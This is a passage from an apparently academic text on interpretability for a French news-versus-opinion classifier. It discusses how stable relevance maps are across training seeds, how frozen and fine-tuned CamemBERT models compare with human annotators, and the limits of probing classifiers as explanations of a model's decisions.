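The last two words matter more in both A's and B's maps, and B's map is just paler. The word that matters most differs between C's and D's maps, and the correlation between them is 0. Yet both pairs have an average map of (1, 1, 3, 3), and each word's two values are 2 apart. Signal and noise are therefore both 1 for each pair, with variances computed by dividing by the number of values.

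Bogaert therefore prefers the mean correlation with the mean explanation. One sets a map aside, averages all the others, and correlates the map with that average. After doing this for every map, one takes the mean of the correlations. For models C, D and E the calculation is:

| Map set aside | Average of the other two | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| C: (2, 0, 4, 2) | (0, 1, 3, 4) | 0.45 |
| D: (0, 2, 2, 4) | (1, 0, 4, 3) | 0.45 |
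| E: (0, 0, 4, 4) | (1, 1, 3, 3) | 1.00 |

The mean is 0.63. A value of 1 means all the maps have the same pattern, and random maps give a value near 0. The measure ignores uniform shifts, such as the one between A and B, so Bogaert combines it with plots of how each word's relevance varies.

These values are higher than correlations between individual maps because averaging removes much of the noise from one of the two maps being compared. In the example, the mean correlation between pairs of maps is 0.47. If each map consists of a shared pattern plus independent noise, its correlation with the average of many others is roughly the square root of its correlation with a single other map. The earlier figures of 0.13 and 0.38 would then correspond to correlations of about 0.35 and 0.62 with an average map.

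### Sentences with a known answer

The toy task with John and James has a known answer, because only the name can reveal the label. Loncour (2025) built it for a master's thesis, *Explainability and machine learning (for text)*, using the same 5,000 Wikipedia sentences in both classes. The models were RoBERTas, because the sentences are in English, and they made almost no errors.

Loncour and Bogaert found that with coherent ten-word sentences, the name had the highest relevance in every model for all 100 sentences tested, and the stability measure was close to 1. Relevance propagation therefore does not produce unstable maps on every task.

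| Change | Effect on the stability of the maps |
|---|---|
| Words in random order | Lower for all but one of 80 sentences, though still close to 1 |
| Period at the end | Lower, with more relevance on the last word |
| 50 words instead of ten | Slightly lower for most sentences |
| "John" against a random word | About 0.7 in the class without the name |
| "John" against nothing, 50 words | About 0.6 on average in the class without the name, and 0.45 at worst |

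Neither word order nor the period helps to tell John from James. Bogaert suspects that the model cannot switch off the relations between words that it learned in pre-training. A more specific conjecture about the period, which goes back to Clark and colleagues (2019), is that attention heads attend to separators and punctuation when they have nothing to contribute. Relevance on the period is an error if a map should mark only words that distinguish the classes, but it may belong there if the map should mark everything that takes part in the computation.

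The class without a name is harder to interpret. In a sentence such as "be is going to the beach tomorrow", a random word has replaced the name and broken the grammar. Loncour found that this word was often the darkest on the average map, so the models had apparently learned to detect the break, and the class still had a marker. Loncour's second version removes the name without replacing it. This makes the sentences one word shorter, which Loncour considers a negligible clue at 50 words. In both versions, the maps for this class are less stable, as one would expect when the label depends on a word being absent.

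Comparisons on real texts, including film reviews, led Loncour to conclude that task difficulty and map stability are not linked. Loncour had earlier thought that the maps for press articles were unstable because the task was difficult, since the maps for John and James were stable.

### Frozen and fine-tuned models

Training only the classification head makes the maps much more stable. Bogaert compared the 100 frozen and 100 fine-tuned CamemBERTs, which are equally accurate. For the fine-tuned models, stability was around 0.5 on long articles and 0.7 on short ones. It was higher for the frozen models on every text shown, regardless of how many top words Bogaert kept in each map. When Bogaert kept only the seven most relevant words in each map of a 51-word text, the maps from the 100 frozen models contained just ten different words in total, while those from the fine-tuned models covered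 most of the text.

The two kinds of model also differed in their average maps. For a short news item, the frozen models gave more relevance to *policiers* ("police officers") and *chargé* ("charged"), while the fine-tuned models gave more to the closing phrase *selon les journalistes* ("according to the journalists"). So although the frozen models were equally accurate and their maps more stable, those maps are not simply less noisy versions of the fine-tuned models' maps.

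The number of bits that training changes is a poor predictor of stability, so it alone is unlikely to explain why frozen models are more stable. Bogaert tested this by quantizing the models after training, storing many of their weights with only four bits each. For the fine-tuned models, this reduced the number of altered bits almost fifty-fold but hardly changed stability. For frozen models, one of the two quantization methods even made the maps of short texts less stable.

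A better explanation is that all 100 frozen models share the same encoder. Relevance passes back to the words through the same twelve layers in every model, and only the small head differs. Bogaert warns that freezing hides the sensitivity more than it removes it. The encoder comes from one random pre-training run, and another run might have produced different maps. Pre-training takes about two weeks on the hardware available to Bogaert, so repeating it 100 times was not feasible. This is why Bogaert requires that linguistic or other means explain the frozen embeddings.

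### How much human readers vary

People also give different reasons for the same judgment, so perfect agreement may be too much to expect of models. *Explanation Variability in Text Classification* (Bogaert, Escouflaire et al., 2026) compares 100 fine-tuned CamemBERTs with 42 French-speaking readers, 26 of them journalism students. The readers labelled excerpts of 69 to 129 tokens as news or opinion and highlighted the words that had led to their choice, using three colours for three degrees of importance. The students read 60 excerpts and were unanimous on 16. Ten of these, five per class, were used for the comparison, and the other 16 readers annotated them too.

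The readers highlighted fewer words, usually in longer stretches, while the models' relevance was scattered over the text. Readers agreed more than models on the single most important word, but the gap narrowed when all words were compared, and for some texts it reversed. With all words included, the models' stability was 0.6 to 0.8 on news but only 0.4 to 0.5 on opinion. The readers were slightly more consistent on opinion than on news, perhaps because columns contain more obvious signs of the author's views.

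Readers and models also highlighted different words. In one opinion excerpt, readers highlighted loaded verbs such as *se gausser* ("mock") and *riposter* ("retaliate"), while the models' average map highlighted connectives such as *toutefois* ("however") and *car* ("because"). In a news excerpt, readers highlighted sources and dates, while the models gave more relevance to quotation marks and the verb *commente* ("comments").

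The team then sorted the models' continuous scores into four levels, like the readers' highlighting, with thresholds that gave each colour the same share of the text. Bogaert reports that the difference in stability between models and readers was then no longer significant for five of the ten excerpts. As Bogaert and colleagues point out, coarser scores produce ties, which can raise correlations by themselves, so this result does not mean that the models' reasons had become more like the readers'. The human figures are also limited, because the ten excerpts were among the clearest of the 60 and readers had to use the highlighting tool's categories.

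So models are not always less consistent than people. This is only slightly reassuring for the editor, who can ask a colleague what they meant by a highlighted phrase but has only the map when the highlighting comes from a model.

### Unfaithful maps or different models

Maps that change with the training seed could mean that relevance propagation produces inaccurate maps of models that work in much the same way. They could also mean that the models rely on different words, in which case faithful maps should differ.

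Bogaert and colleagues suggested the first possibility in their original study. A transformer may use many features at once, and a format with one score per word may be too simple to represent them, so small differences in training could produce large differences in the map. The class without a name supports this for one kind of text, where the format cannot show the real reason. Quantization offers little support, since simplifying the weights did not stabilise the maps, but it is a weak test because the models were already trained. The frozen models are evidence against the format being the only cause, because their maps are fairly stable even though they use the same architecture and the same kind of map.

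Equivalent models can differ in the labels they choose as well as in their maps. On one of the ten excerpts in the comparison with readers, 43 models chose opinion and 57 chose news, although all 42 readers chose opinion. In the maps of the 43, the word that stood out most consistently was *raison*, from *avoir raison* ("to be right"), which readers had also rated highest. In the maps of the 57, the most consistent word was *autorise* ("authorises"), a verb inside a quotation. The split in the labels shows that the seed changed how the models handled this text. The difference between the maps is weaker evidence of this, because relevance propagation gives different maps for "news" and "opinion" even within one model.

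The John and James task is often the best argument for trusting the method, but it covers only the case where a single word determines the answer. Bogaert notes that even in this task, a model could combine the name with any other word in the sentence and still be right every time. If different seeds led to different combinations, faithful maps would differ from seed to seed. Stability is also weak evidence that a method works, since a method that always shaded the first word of an article would be perfectly stable but useless to the editor.

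Fine-tuned models therefore probably differ in how they reach a label, but these experiments do not show that the differences lie in the words the maps highlight. Deleting words would test whether they do. If they do, removing the quotation marks from the passage about the motion should lower the news score mainly for seeds 1 and 2, and removing the political nouns should lower it mainly for seed 3. Bogaert's seed experiments compare maps with one another and do not include such a test.

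They do not include probes for linguistic features either, so they do not show whether a list of probed features would be any more stable than a map. In frozen models, an article has the same final-layer embedding whatever the seed of the head, so a probe for first-person pronouns always gets the same input, and only the probe's own training can vary. The heads might still use the pronouns differently. In fine-tuned models, the embedding itself changes with the seed, and since most of its variance reflects the decision, a feature that a probe can detect in one model may be harder to detect in the next. Anyone who explains a fine-tuned classifier by its probed features would have to repeat the probing on several equivalent models and report which features appear in all of them.

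## How a probe reads a linguistic feature from the final-layer embedding

A probe predicts a property of an article, such as whether it contains first-person pronouns, from the final-layer embedding h alone. If it succeeds on new articles, the feature is decodable from h. Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers* that probing accuracy depends on the probe and its training texts as well as on the model under study and that model's training data.

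### Training a probe for first-person pronouns

Suppose a researcher has 2,500 press articles, half opinion and half news. A short program labels an article "yes" if it contains a first-person pronoun such as *je*, *moi* or *nous*, and "no" otherwise. The program should search only the first 512 tokens, because CamemBERT reads no further and later pronouns cannot affect h. (Features such as irony need human annotators, so labelled texts are much harder to obtain.) The researcher runs every article through CamemBERT once, stores the embeddings and sets 500 aside for the test.

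The usual probe is a logistic regression:

g(h) = σ(v·h + c)

The probe multiplies each of the embedding's 768 numbers by a weight from v, then adds up the products and the constant c. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns the sum into a probability. A positive sum gives a probability above 0.5, which counts as "yes".

Training starts with all weights at zero, so the output is 0.5 for every article. A column that contains *je* might have the embedding (0.8, 0.4, 0.6), shortened here to three numbers. Its correct output is 1, so the error is 0.5. The training procedure multiplies the embedding by this error and by a small step size, here 0.1, and adds the result to the weights. This changes v to (0.04, 0.02, 0.03) and c to 0.05, and raises the output for this column from 0.50 to 0.53. For an article without pronouns, the procedure subtracts a multiple of its embedding from the weights. After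 many passes over the 2,000 training articles, the weights change very little.

Suppose the final weights are v = (1.5, −0.5, 2.0) and c = −1. Three of the test articles might then come out like this:

| Article | Embedding | v·h + c | Output | Contains a pronoun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Column written in the first person | (0.6, 0.2, 0.9) | 1.6 | 0.83 | Yes |
| Agency dispatch | (−0.2, 0.6, 0.1) | −1.4 | 0.20 | No |
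| Column with a single *je* | (0.2, 0.4, 0.3) | −0.3 | 0.43 | Yes |

The probe gets the first two right and the third wrong. If it gets 440 of the 500 test articles right, its accuracy is 88%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 85 to 91%.

The accuracy describes how reliably embeddings in general indicate the feature, while the output of 0.43 describes one embedding. The 88% accuracy therefore does not justify listing first-person pronouns in an explanation of the decision on the third article, because the probe did not detect them in that article's embedding, even though the text contains *je*. An output of 0.83 estimates the probability that the text contains a pronoun, not how many pronouns there are or how much they contributed to the label.

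For the many features that are quantities, such as the share of adjectives, the probe predicts a number. Miaschi, Brunato and colleagues (2020), in *Linguistic Profiling of a Neural Language Model*, trained linear probes to predict 68 properties of English sentences from the vector of BERT's first token. The correlation between predicted and true values averaged 0.69 across features and layers.

### What the accuracy has to beat

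Part of the 88% accuracy requires no knowledge of French. In the same invented example, suppose 210 of the 250 opinion articles in the test set contain a first-person pronoun, as do 90 of the 250 news articles, mostly inside quotations.

| Method of prediction | Correct out of 500 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 300 | 60% |
| Probe on an untrained encoder | 350 | 70% |
| "Yes" for opinion, "no" for news | 370 | 74% |
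| Probe on CamemBERT | 440 | 88% |

The majority-class baseline in the first row matters most when one class is rare. *Do BERT Embeddings Encode Narrative Dimensions?* (2026) probes BERT for categories such as time and causality in fiction. In its data, 3,570 of 5,088 words belong to the category "others" and only 25 to causality. Always choosing "others" would be right 70% of the time, so a probe could have respectable accuracy and still miss every instance of causality.

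An untrained encoder has CamemBERT's architecture but random parameters. Belinkov notes that probes can decode a good deal even from such encoders. This makes sense because the random layers still pass on traces of which tokens went in and how many, and a longer article is more likely to contain a pronoun. In the example, pre-training accounts for the 18-point difference between 70% and 88%.

Sentence length is worth checking separately. Miaschi and colleagues found that length alone had an average correlation of 0.38 with their features. For measures of the syntactic tree, the correlation was 0.70 for length and 0.78 for the probe, so a probe that had picked up little more than length would still have scored well. For vocabulary richness, it was 0.23 for length and 0.78 for the probe. Length is also a risk in the RTBF corpus, where opinion articles are about twice as long as news articles.

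The 74% in the third row is the most awkward comparison for a genre classifier, because a probe could reach it by reading the genre from h and guessing the pronouns from the genre. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) describes conditional probing, a 2021 method that controls for correlated features by pairing the embedding with a control variable. Here one would give the probe the genre label as well and measure how much better it predicts the pronouns with the embedding than with the label alone.

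### Control tasks and selectivity

Even a probe that beats these baselines may succeed because of its own capacity to learn. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that predict a word's part of speech from its vector. If the vector identifies the word, a large enough probe can memorise that *banalité* is a noun, as it could memorise any other fact about the word, and high accuracy would then reflect this memorisation.

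Hewitt and Liang's control task measures a probe's capacity to memorise words. It gives each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stays the same in every sentence. *Banalité* might always be a "verb" and *affligeante* always a "preposition". Since there is no grammatical pattern, a probe can do well only by memorising words. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang computed it for ELMo, a recurrent language model, with 45 parts of speech.

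| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The accuracies on the real tags were practically the same, but the large probe learned the meaningless tags almost as well as the real ones. Shrinking its hidden layer helped, but dropout, the most common way to constrain probes at the time, did not help consistently.

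Belinkov remarks that it is less clear how to apply control tasks to properties of whole sentences. The usual substitute is to shuffle the labels among the texts. If the pronoun probe scores 58% when trained and tested on shuffled labels, its selectivity is 88 − 58 = 30 points. This control is weaker than the original, in which words reappear in the test set with the same random tags, so a probe can score well by memorising them. Here the test articles are new, so memorising labels doesn't help, and even a huge probe will score near chance. The 30-point difference therefore shows that embeddings and labels are related, but shows little about the probe's capacity.

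*Type and Complexity Signals in Multilingual Question Representations* (Kokot and Poelman, 2025) probed a multilingual transformer for the difference between yes/no questions and questions with words like "who". It used shuffled labels as a control, but its comparison with classifiers trained on weighted counts of word fragments, without any embeddings, is more informative. In English, the best probe reached 97.3% and the best count-based classifier 83.6%. In Arabic, where a particle can mark yes/no questions, the count-based classifier did better, with 97.4% against the probe's 85.7%. First-person pronouns are more like the Arabic case, since a simple word search finds all of them. *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to detect whether a model has seen a benchmark in training, requires both a control task with random labels and the strongest classifier one can build from surface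 differences between the texts.

### Simple or powerful probes

Hewitt and Liang's results favour simple probes. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue for the opposite. In their view, a probe should estimate how much information an embedding R contains about a feature T, which is the mutual information

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

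H(T) is the uncertainty about the feature before one sees the embedding, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. H(T | R) cannot be computed directly, but the expected value of a probe's average loss on new texts, measured in bits, is at least H(T | R). Subtracting this expected loss from H(T) therefore gives a lower bound on the information the embedding carries about the feature.

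In the pronoun example, 60% of the articles are "yes", so H(T) is 0.97 bits. If the logistic regression has an average loss of 0.45 bits, the embedding holds at least 0.52 bits about the pronouns. If a larger network reduces the loss to 0.30 bits, the embedding holds at least 0.67 bits. The larger network gives a better estimate of the information in h but doesn't add to it. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that one should always use the best-performing probe, and that finding a feature in an embedding is the same as learning to predict it. They also ask why a probe should lose credit for memorising, when knowing the words of a language partly requires memory.

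The next step in the argument casts doubt on probing as a whole. The encoder computes h from the text, so it cannot add information about the text. If no two texts have exactly the same embedding, it also loses none, because one could in principle recover the text from h. The embedding then contains exactly as much information about any feature as the text does. A word search of the text fully settles the question of pronouns, so h must contain all 0.97 bits. The same holds for an untrained encoder if its embeddings are all different. On this view, the gap between 70% and 88% cannot be a difference in the amount of information.

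Pimentel and colleagues' experiments with a multilingual BERT in eleven languages fit this deflationary view. They compared BERT with fastText, which assigns each word one fixed vector. BERT's vectors gave more information about parts of speech in only five languages. They gave more information about grammatical relations between words in all eleven, but the gain was at most 12% of the total uncertainty. In some languages the estimated gain for parts of speech was negative, which is impossible in theory. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to limited training data, which made the information in BERT's vectors harder to extract.

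### What "easily decodable" can mean

Pimentel and colleagues accept that a probe may instead measure how easily a feature can be extracted, but they knew of almost no attempt to define this. For a text classifier, we could define it by what the classification head can compute. The head begins by taking weighted sums of the numbers in h. If a weighted sum is enough to detect pronouns, a single unit of the head could detect them too. A feature that only a deep network can extract from h is of little use to such a shallow head. Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues (2020) give a similar reason for choosing linear probes in *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge*. Even if the head could detect a feature, it may not use it.

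Another definition accounts for both the probe's complexity and its errors. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how many bits it takes to send all the labels to someone who already has the embeddings. One way to do this is to send a description of the probe, followed by corrections for its errors. With invented numbers, a linear probe might take 200 bits to describe and 400 to correct, while a large network might take 900 to describe and 100 to correct. The large network is more accurate, but the linear probe's message is shorter, at 600 bits against 1,000. Under this measure, a feature is easy to decode if the shortest message is short. The measure also distinguishes the trained encoder from the untrained one, even if both contain the same information in principle.

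Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, derive the choice of probe by imagining two language models that produce identical scores for every input but have different internal numbers. They prove that, if both models end in a linear head and certain other conditions hold, an affine map h′ = Ah + b, with A invertible, converts one model's final-layer embeddings into the other's. If a type of probe can find a property in one model, the same type should then be able to find it in the other. Linear probes meet this requirement, because a weighted sum of h is also a weighted sum of h′ plus a constant. Probes restricted to a few of the embedding's 768 numbers do not, because the map mixes the numbers.

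They also show that, among families of probes with a finite number of coefficients to adjust, only polynomials up to a fixed degree pass. Linear probes are the polynomials of degree 1. A degree-2 probe can also multiply pairs of numbers in h. Suppose one number in h is positive for a plural subject and negative for a singular one, and a second number does the same for the verb. Subject and verb agree when both numbers have the same sign, so their product detects agreement, which no weighted sum can do. On a task of this kind, a probe built around a single product of two weighted sums beat linear probes by 17 to 20 points of AUROC, the probability (here in percent) of ranking a positive example above a negative one. A complete degree-2 probe for CamemBERT would need 296,065 coefficients, compared with 769 for a linear probe, so restrictions like the single product are necessary in practice.

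The theorem about identical scores requires a head with at least as many outputs as the embedding has dimensions. Language models meet this condition because they score every token in a large vocabulary, but the classifier of news and opinion computes only two scores from a 768-dimensional embedding. Two such classifiers could give identical scores for every article even if the parts of their embeddings that don't affect the scores had little in common. This is another reason to repeat the probing on several equivalent models.

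Evidence from newer models mostly supports linear probes. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) probed 25 models, from BERT to models with eight billion parameters, in six languages including French. The probes predicted a word's inflection (plural or past tense, for example) and its lexeme (the dictionary word it belongs to) from its vector. Linear probes predicted inflection with a selectivity of 0.4 to 0.6. Their accuracy was above 90% at most depths in every language except Turkish, where it was slightly lower. Their accuracy on lexemes started high and fell in deeper layers, and selectivity was close to zero throughout. Probes with a hidden layer were somewhat more accurate on lexemes but less selective, so part of their gain probably came from memorisation.

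This suggests that grammatical categories are safer to include in a list of probed features than particular words. Li and Subramani acknowledge that the comparison is not quite fair, because there are far more lexemes than inflections to choose from. They also probed each word's own vector, whereas h is the start marker's vector and has to represent a whole article.

Low probe accuracy is harder to interpret than high accuracy. According to Rocchetti and Ferrara, in *Processing and Representation of Linguistic Properties in Large Language Models*, the feature may be absent, or the embedding may encode it in a way the probe cannot read. The feature may also have been easier to read in an earlier layer. *Where meaning lives* (2026) tested 58 psycholinguistic features in ten transformers and never found the highest selectivity in the final layer. The final layer is still the right one to probe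 for a proxy explanation, because the classification head receives only the final-layer embedding.

### How fine-tuning changes what is decodable

The account so far applies most simply to a frozen model, because fine-tuning changes the embeddings to suit one task. Mosbach and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT on several tasks and trained linear probes before and after. The table covers two of these tasks, judging whether sentences are grammatical and judging whether film reviews are positive. It shows the change in probing accuracy, in percentage points, averaged over the upper six layers of RoBERTa. The probes used either the first token's vector or the average of all the tokens' vectors.

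| What the probe had to detect | Grammaticality, first token | Grammaticality, average | Sentiment, first token | Sentiment, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two neighbouring words swapped | +5.35 | +1.74 | −7.22 | −4.87 |
| Two clauses in the wrong order | +1.84 | +0.02 | −0.63 | −3.83 |
| One word replaced by an odd one | +1.05 | −0.55 | −2.40 | −3.61 |

Swapped words became easier to detect after training on grammaticality and harder after training on sentiment, as one would expect if a model keeps the information its task requires. But the gains nearly disappeared when the probe used the average over all tokens. Mosbach and colleagues found that the first token spreads its attention more widely after this training, so it may just have collected information that was already present at other positions. The losses are also ambiguous, because linear probes like theirs cannot show whether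 fine-tuning removed a feature or only made it no longer linearly separable.

Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, examined the geometry of the embeddings directly by dividing them into non-overlapping clusters that each contain only one label. Before fine-tuning, it took 162 clusters to separate 50 types of question. Afterwards it took 51, so nearly every type formed a single group. When the groups were already separate, fine-tuning pushed them further apart.

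Fine-tuning affected other features differently, depending on how they related to the task. Zhou and Srikumar probed for 40 functions of prepositions and got 87.75% accuracy with the original BERT. Fine-tuning on a related classification of prepositions raised this to 88.53%. Fine-tuning on parts of speech, which puts all prepositions in the same class, moved all 40 groups closer to their neighbours and reduced accuracy to 83.24%. These probes had two hidden layers, so a loss of linear separability alone cannot explain the drop. Most of the information still survived, even though the training task did not reward keeping it.

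French models show the same separation more sharply. Fosse, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Une étude statistique des plongements dans les modèles transformers pour le français* (2022), fine-tuned CamemBERT and the similar FlauBERT to tell positive from negative reviews. They compared the first token's vector for one text with those for the other texts by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones. In the fine-tuned CamemBERT, the similarity was close to 1 for texts of the same class and about −0.8 for texts of the other class. Before fine-tuning, cosine similarity did not separate the classes. Fine-tuning also reduced the final layer's effective rank, roughly the number of dimensions used across a sample of tokens, from 430 to 207 in CamemBERT and from 522 to 341 in FlauBERT.

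If the concentration were complete, h would take just two values, one for each class, and a probe could give only two different outputs. It could then tell articles with pronouns from those without only as well as the genre does. The fine-tuned CamemBERT for news and opinion comes fairly close to this, with more than 95% of the variance in one direction. But a probe may still be able to decode a feature that has little variance. If the values along the direction that represents pronouns shrink to a hundredth of their former size, a logistic regression can compensate with weights a hundred times as large. Most training procedures penalise large weights, so a researcher should rescale the directions first, although this also magnifies any noise in them.

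An experiment by Bogaert, Jean and colleagues suggests that much of the information in an encoder's embeddings survives fine-tuning. They fine-tuned CamemBERT to distinguish news from opinion, then trained a new classification head on its embeddings to judge French film reviews. It reached 94.32% accuracy, against 94.31% with the original frozen encoder, so training on genre did not make sentiment harder to read. When they reversed the tasks, the encoder fine-tuned on film reviews gave 95.50% on news and opinion, against 96.20% for the frozen one. But the two tasks are related, since columnists and film critics both evaluate things, and features unconnected to genre may be preserved less well. Miaschi and colleagues found that BERT's embeddings encoded a wide range of linguistic properties less precisely after fine-tuning to identify a writer's native language.

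Fine-tuning can also inflate a probe's score. First-person pronouns are more common in opinion articles, and genre is the easiest feature to read from a fine-tuned embedding, so a probe can predict pronouns from genre. In the invented example, a pronoun probe that scored 76% on the fine-tuned model would be well above the majority class and the untrained encoder, but only two points above the accuracy possible from genre alone. Probing within each genre would remove this advantage. Always predicting "yes" is right for 84% of the opinion articles, and always predicting "no" is right for 64% of the news articles. A probe would have to beat both figures to show that the embeddings of both genres contain information about pronouns.

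## Whether a feature's presence in the embedding can explain the decision

Suppose the probe for first-person pronouns passes every check so far. It beats the majority class, the untrained encoder and a guess from the genre on several equivalent models. The classifier labels a column as opinion, the probe detects pronouns in the column's embedding, and someone tells the editor that the label is "opinion" partly because of the pronouns. The probe is evidence that the embedding contains information about pronouns, but the editor has also been told that the classification head used that information.

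### Calls for a linguistic explanation

The idea appears in Bogaert's condition for relying on a frozen encoder. Bogaert and Standaert had already stated this condition in *Does a Reduced Fine-Tuning Surface Impact the Stability of the Explanations*, where they required the encoder to be "itself explainable via other (e.g., linguistic) means". They do not specify which means, and in the thesis's conclusion, Bogaert calls for explanations in formats other than shaded words but does not mention probes. The condition also concerns the embeddings, so a linguist could meet it by describing what the 768 numbers represent, without explaining why a particular article got its label.

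*From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) goes further and counts probing as a kind of explanation. It surveys methods that describe a network in terms of concepts, such as stripes in an image or the tense of a sentence. Lee, Lanza and Wermter hope that identifying the concepts a network uses for a given input will tell people what its output is based on. But they concede that the network need not use what a probe detects, because researchers train the probe separately. Finding a concept with a probe therefore doesn't show that the output is based on it.

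The survey also mentions work by Ribeiro and Leite that comes close to explaining single decisions by probed features. Classifiers find the concepts "long train" and "freight train" in a network's activations, and a knowledge base contains the rule that a long train that is also a freight train is a long freight train. Together they explain the conclusion "long freight train". This works largely because the rule is true by definition. Opinion articles have no such definition, since a column can do without *je* and a dispatch can quote a minister who says it, so an explanation of genre has to rely on statistical association.

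### The argument

The reasoning behind a list of probed features goes roughly like this:

1. The classification head computes the label from the final-layer embedding and nothing else.
2. A probe can decode the feature from this article's embedding.
3. The feature is more common in articles of the predicted class.
4. So the feature is among the grounds of this decision.

In this argument, a ground has to be something that made a difference to the label. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, rely on an account of causation from the philosophy of science in which X is a direct cause of Y if some intervention on X would change Y, or its probability, while everything else stays fixed. By this standard, pronouns are a ground if changing only the information about pronouns in the embedding would change the class score. The two premises about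 decoding and frequency concern only what tends to occur together, as a falling barometer and a storm do, and not what would happen under such an intervention.

On a weaker reading, a ground is any good reason for the label, whether or not the classifier relied on it. An explanation that cites such a ground would be plausible, but there would be no reason to think it faithful. For example, first-person pronouns are a good reason to call an article opinion, but an editor could give that explanation without running the classifier.

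### Features that disappear before the final layer

The premise about the head is true because h is the head's only input, but it leaves out what the twelve layers below compute. For example, when a sentiment classifier processes *ce film n'est pas mauvais* ("this film is not bad"), a middle layer may combine the negation with *mauvais* and pass on something like "favourable". If the final embedding then contains only that judgement, a probe will not detect the negation there, even though it reversed the label.

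Quotation could have the same effect in press articles. A dispatch may contain *je* only because a minister said it. Suppose the encoder identifies the speaker in a middle layer, and the final embedding records only whether the journalist writes in the first person. A probe for "contains *je*" would perform poorly, and pronouns would be left out of the list even though they mattered to the decision. A probe for "*je* outside quotation marks" might perform well, so whether a feature appears in the explanation can depend on how it is defined.

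It is hard to say how often this happens in fine-tuned models. Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues found in *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* that fine-tuning mainly affects BERT's top layers, where the head gets its input. But they found no catastrophic forgetting of linguistic phenomena, so wholesale loss seems unlikely. Probing every layer would reveal features that weaken in higher layers. But the argument above doesn't apply to a feature that a probe finds only in the eighth layer, because it depends on the head receiving the feature.

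Lost features make the list incomplete. They do not make anything on it false.

### A feature that the head ignores

The inference from the premises to the conclusion fails even when the probe is perfect. Imagine an embedding of only two numbers, h₁ and h₂, and a head that computes

class score = 3h₁ + 0h₂

and labels an article as opinion if the score is positive. The first number represents the genre, and the second is 1 if the article contains a first-person pronoun and −1 if it does not.

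| Articles | Number | h₁ | h₂ | Class score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion, with pronoun | 40 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Opinion, without | 10 | 1 | −1 | 3 |
| News, with pronoun | 10 | −1 | 1 | −3 |
| News, without | 40 | −1 | −1 | −3 |

The head's only inputs are these two numbers. A probe that uses the sign of h₂ is right about all 100 articles. Pronouns occur in 80% of opinion articles and 20% of news articles. For each of the 40 columns with pronouns, all three premises are true but the conclusion is false, because changing h₂ from 1 to −1 leaves the score at 3.

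CamemBERT's head is unlikely to ignore one of the 768 numbers completely. It does, however, reduce all of them to one difference between two scores:

s(h) = u · tanh(W₁h + b₁) + c

Here u is the opinion row of W₂ minus the news row, and c is a constant. At any embedding, the gradient of s is a single vector, and small steps at right angles to it leave the score practically unchanged. The 768-dimensional space has 767 independent directions at right angles to the gradient, and a random direction typically has a cosine of only about 0.04 with it. Linguistic features are not random directions, and one that is more common in opinion articles probably aligns more closely with the gradient. Still, the embedding can hold a lot of information that hardly affects the label.

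Millière and Buckner compare probing with throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough equipment, someone might work out the word from the ripples, but this would not show that the pond represents the word. The comparison is not a perfect fit for CamemBERT, which was pre-trained to predict words from context, so its embeddings are more than accidental traces. But it still applies here, because being able to recover the pronouns from h does not show that the head uses them.

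Some classifiers, such as the concept bottleneck models that Lee and colleagues also describe, avoid the problem by design. One layer has a neuron for each named concept, and the final classifier receives only these neurons' outputs. If that classifier is linear, anyone can check how much weight it gives to each concept. But building such a model requires concept labels for the training texts, and the result would be a different classifier from the one the editor asked about.

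### A probe that detects only the class

In the two-number example, the embedding contained the feature, but a probe can also score well when the embedding contains only the class. If we remove h₂ and keep the same 100 articles, with pronouns in 80% of opinion and 20% of news, the best a probe can do is predict "yes" for every opinion article and "no" for every news article.

| Articles | Probe's accuracy | Accuracy of always giving the commoner answer |
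|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 80% | 50% |
| The 50 opinion articles | 80% | 80% |
| The 50 news articles | 80% | 80% |

The probe scores 30 points higher than the baseline over all the articles, but no higher within either class. It cannot distinguish a column with *je* from one without it, because both have the same embedding. Shuffling the labels would not reveal this, since a probe trained on shuffled labels would score about 50% and selectivity would still be high, at 30 points.

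An explanation based on this probe would be circular. The probe predicted pronouns from whatever in the embedding produced the article's "opinion" label, and the pronouns then serve as a reason for that label. This is a real risk with the fine-tuned CamemBERT, whose embeddings mostly reflect the decision.

The same problem affects the probe's output for a single article. In the earlier example with 500 test articles, the probe gave a column written in the first person an output of 0.83. In that test set, 84% of the opinion articles contain a pronoun, so the genre alone gives a probability of 0.84. The probe's output therefore adds nothing to the genre, even though it looks like a confident detection. The premise about decoding holds for *this article* only if the probe's output differs from the usual rate in the article's class.

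### Conditional probing

Conditional probing deals with this by giving the probe the class from the start. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) proposed it in *Conditional probing*, where the known information was usually a word's vector before the model had taken any context into account. With that subtracted, they could decode parts of speech in deeper layers than ordinary probing had suggested. For a genre classifier, the known information is the genre C, and the quantity of interest is

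gain = H(F | C) − H(F | C, h)

H(F | C) is the uncertainty about the feature F that remains when one knows the genre, and H(F | C, h) is what remains when one knows the embedding too. To estimate the gain, a researcher trains two probes, one that receives the genre label followed by 768 zeros and one that receives the genre label followed by the embedding. The estimated gain is the first probe's average loss on new articles minus the second's, in bits. The label C can also include other known facts, such as length and newspaper section, which is more practical than splitting the articles into ever smaller groups.

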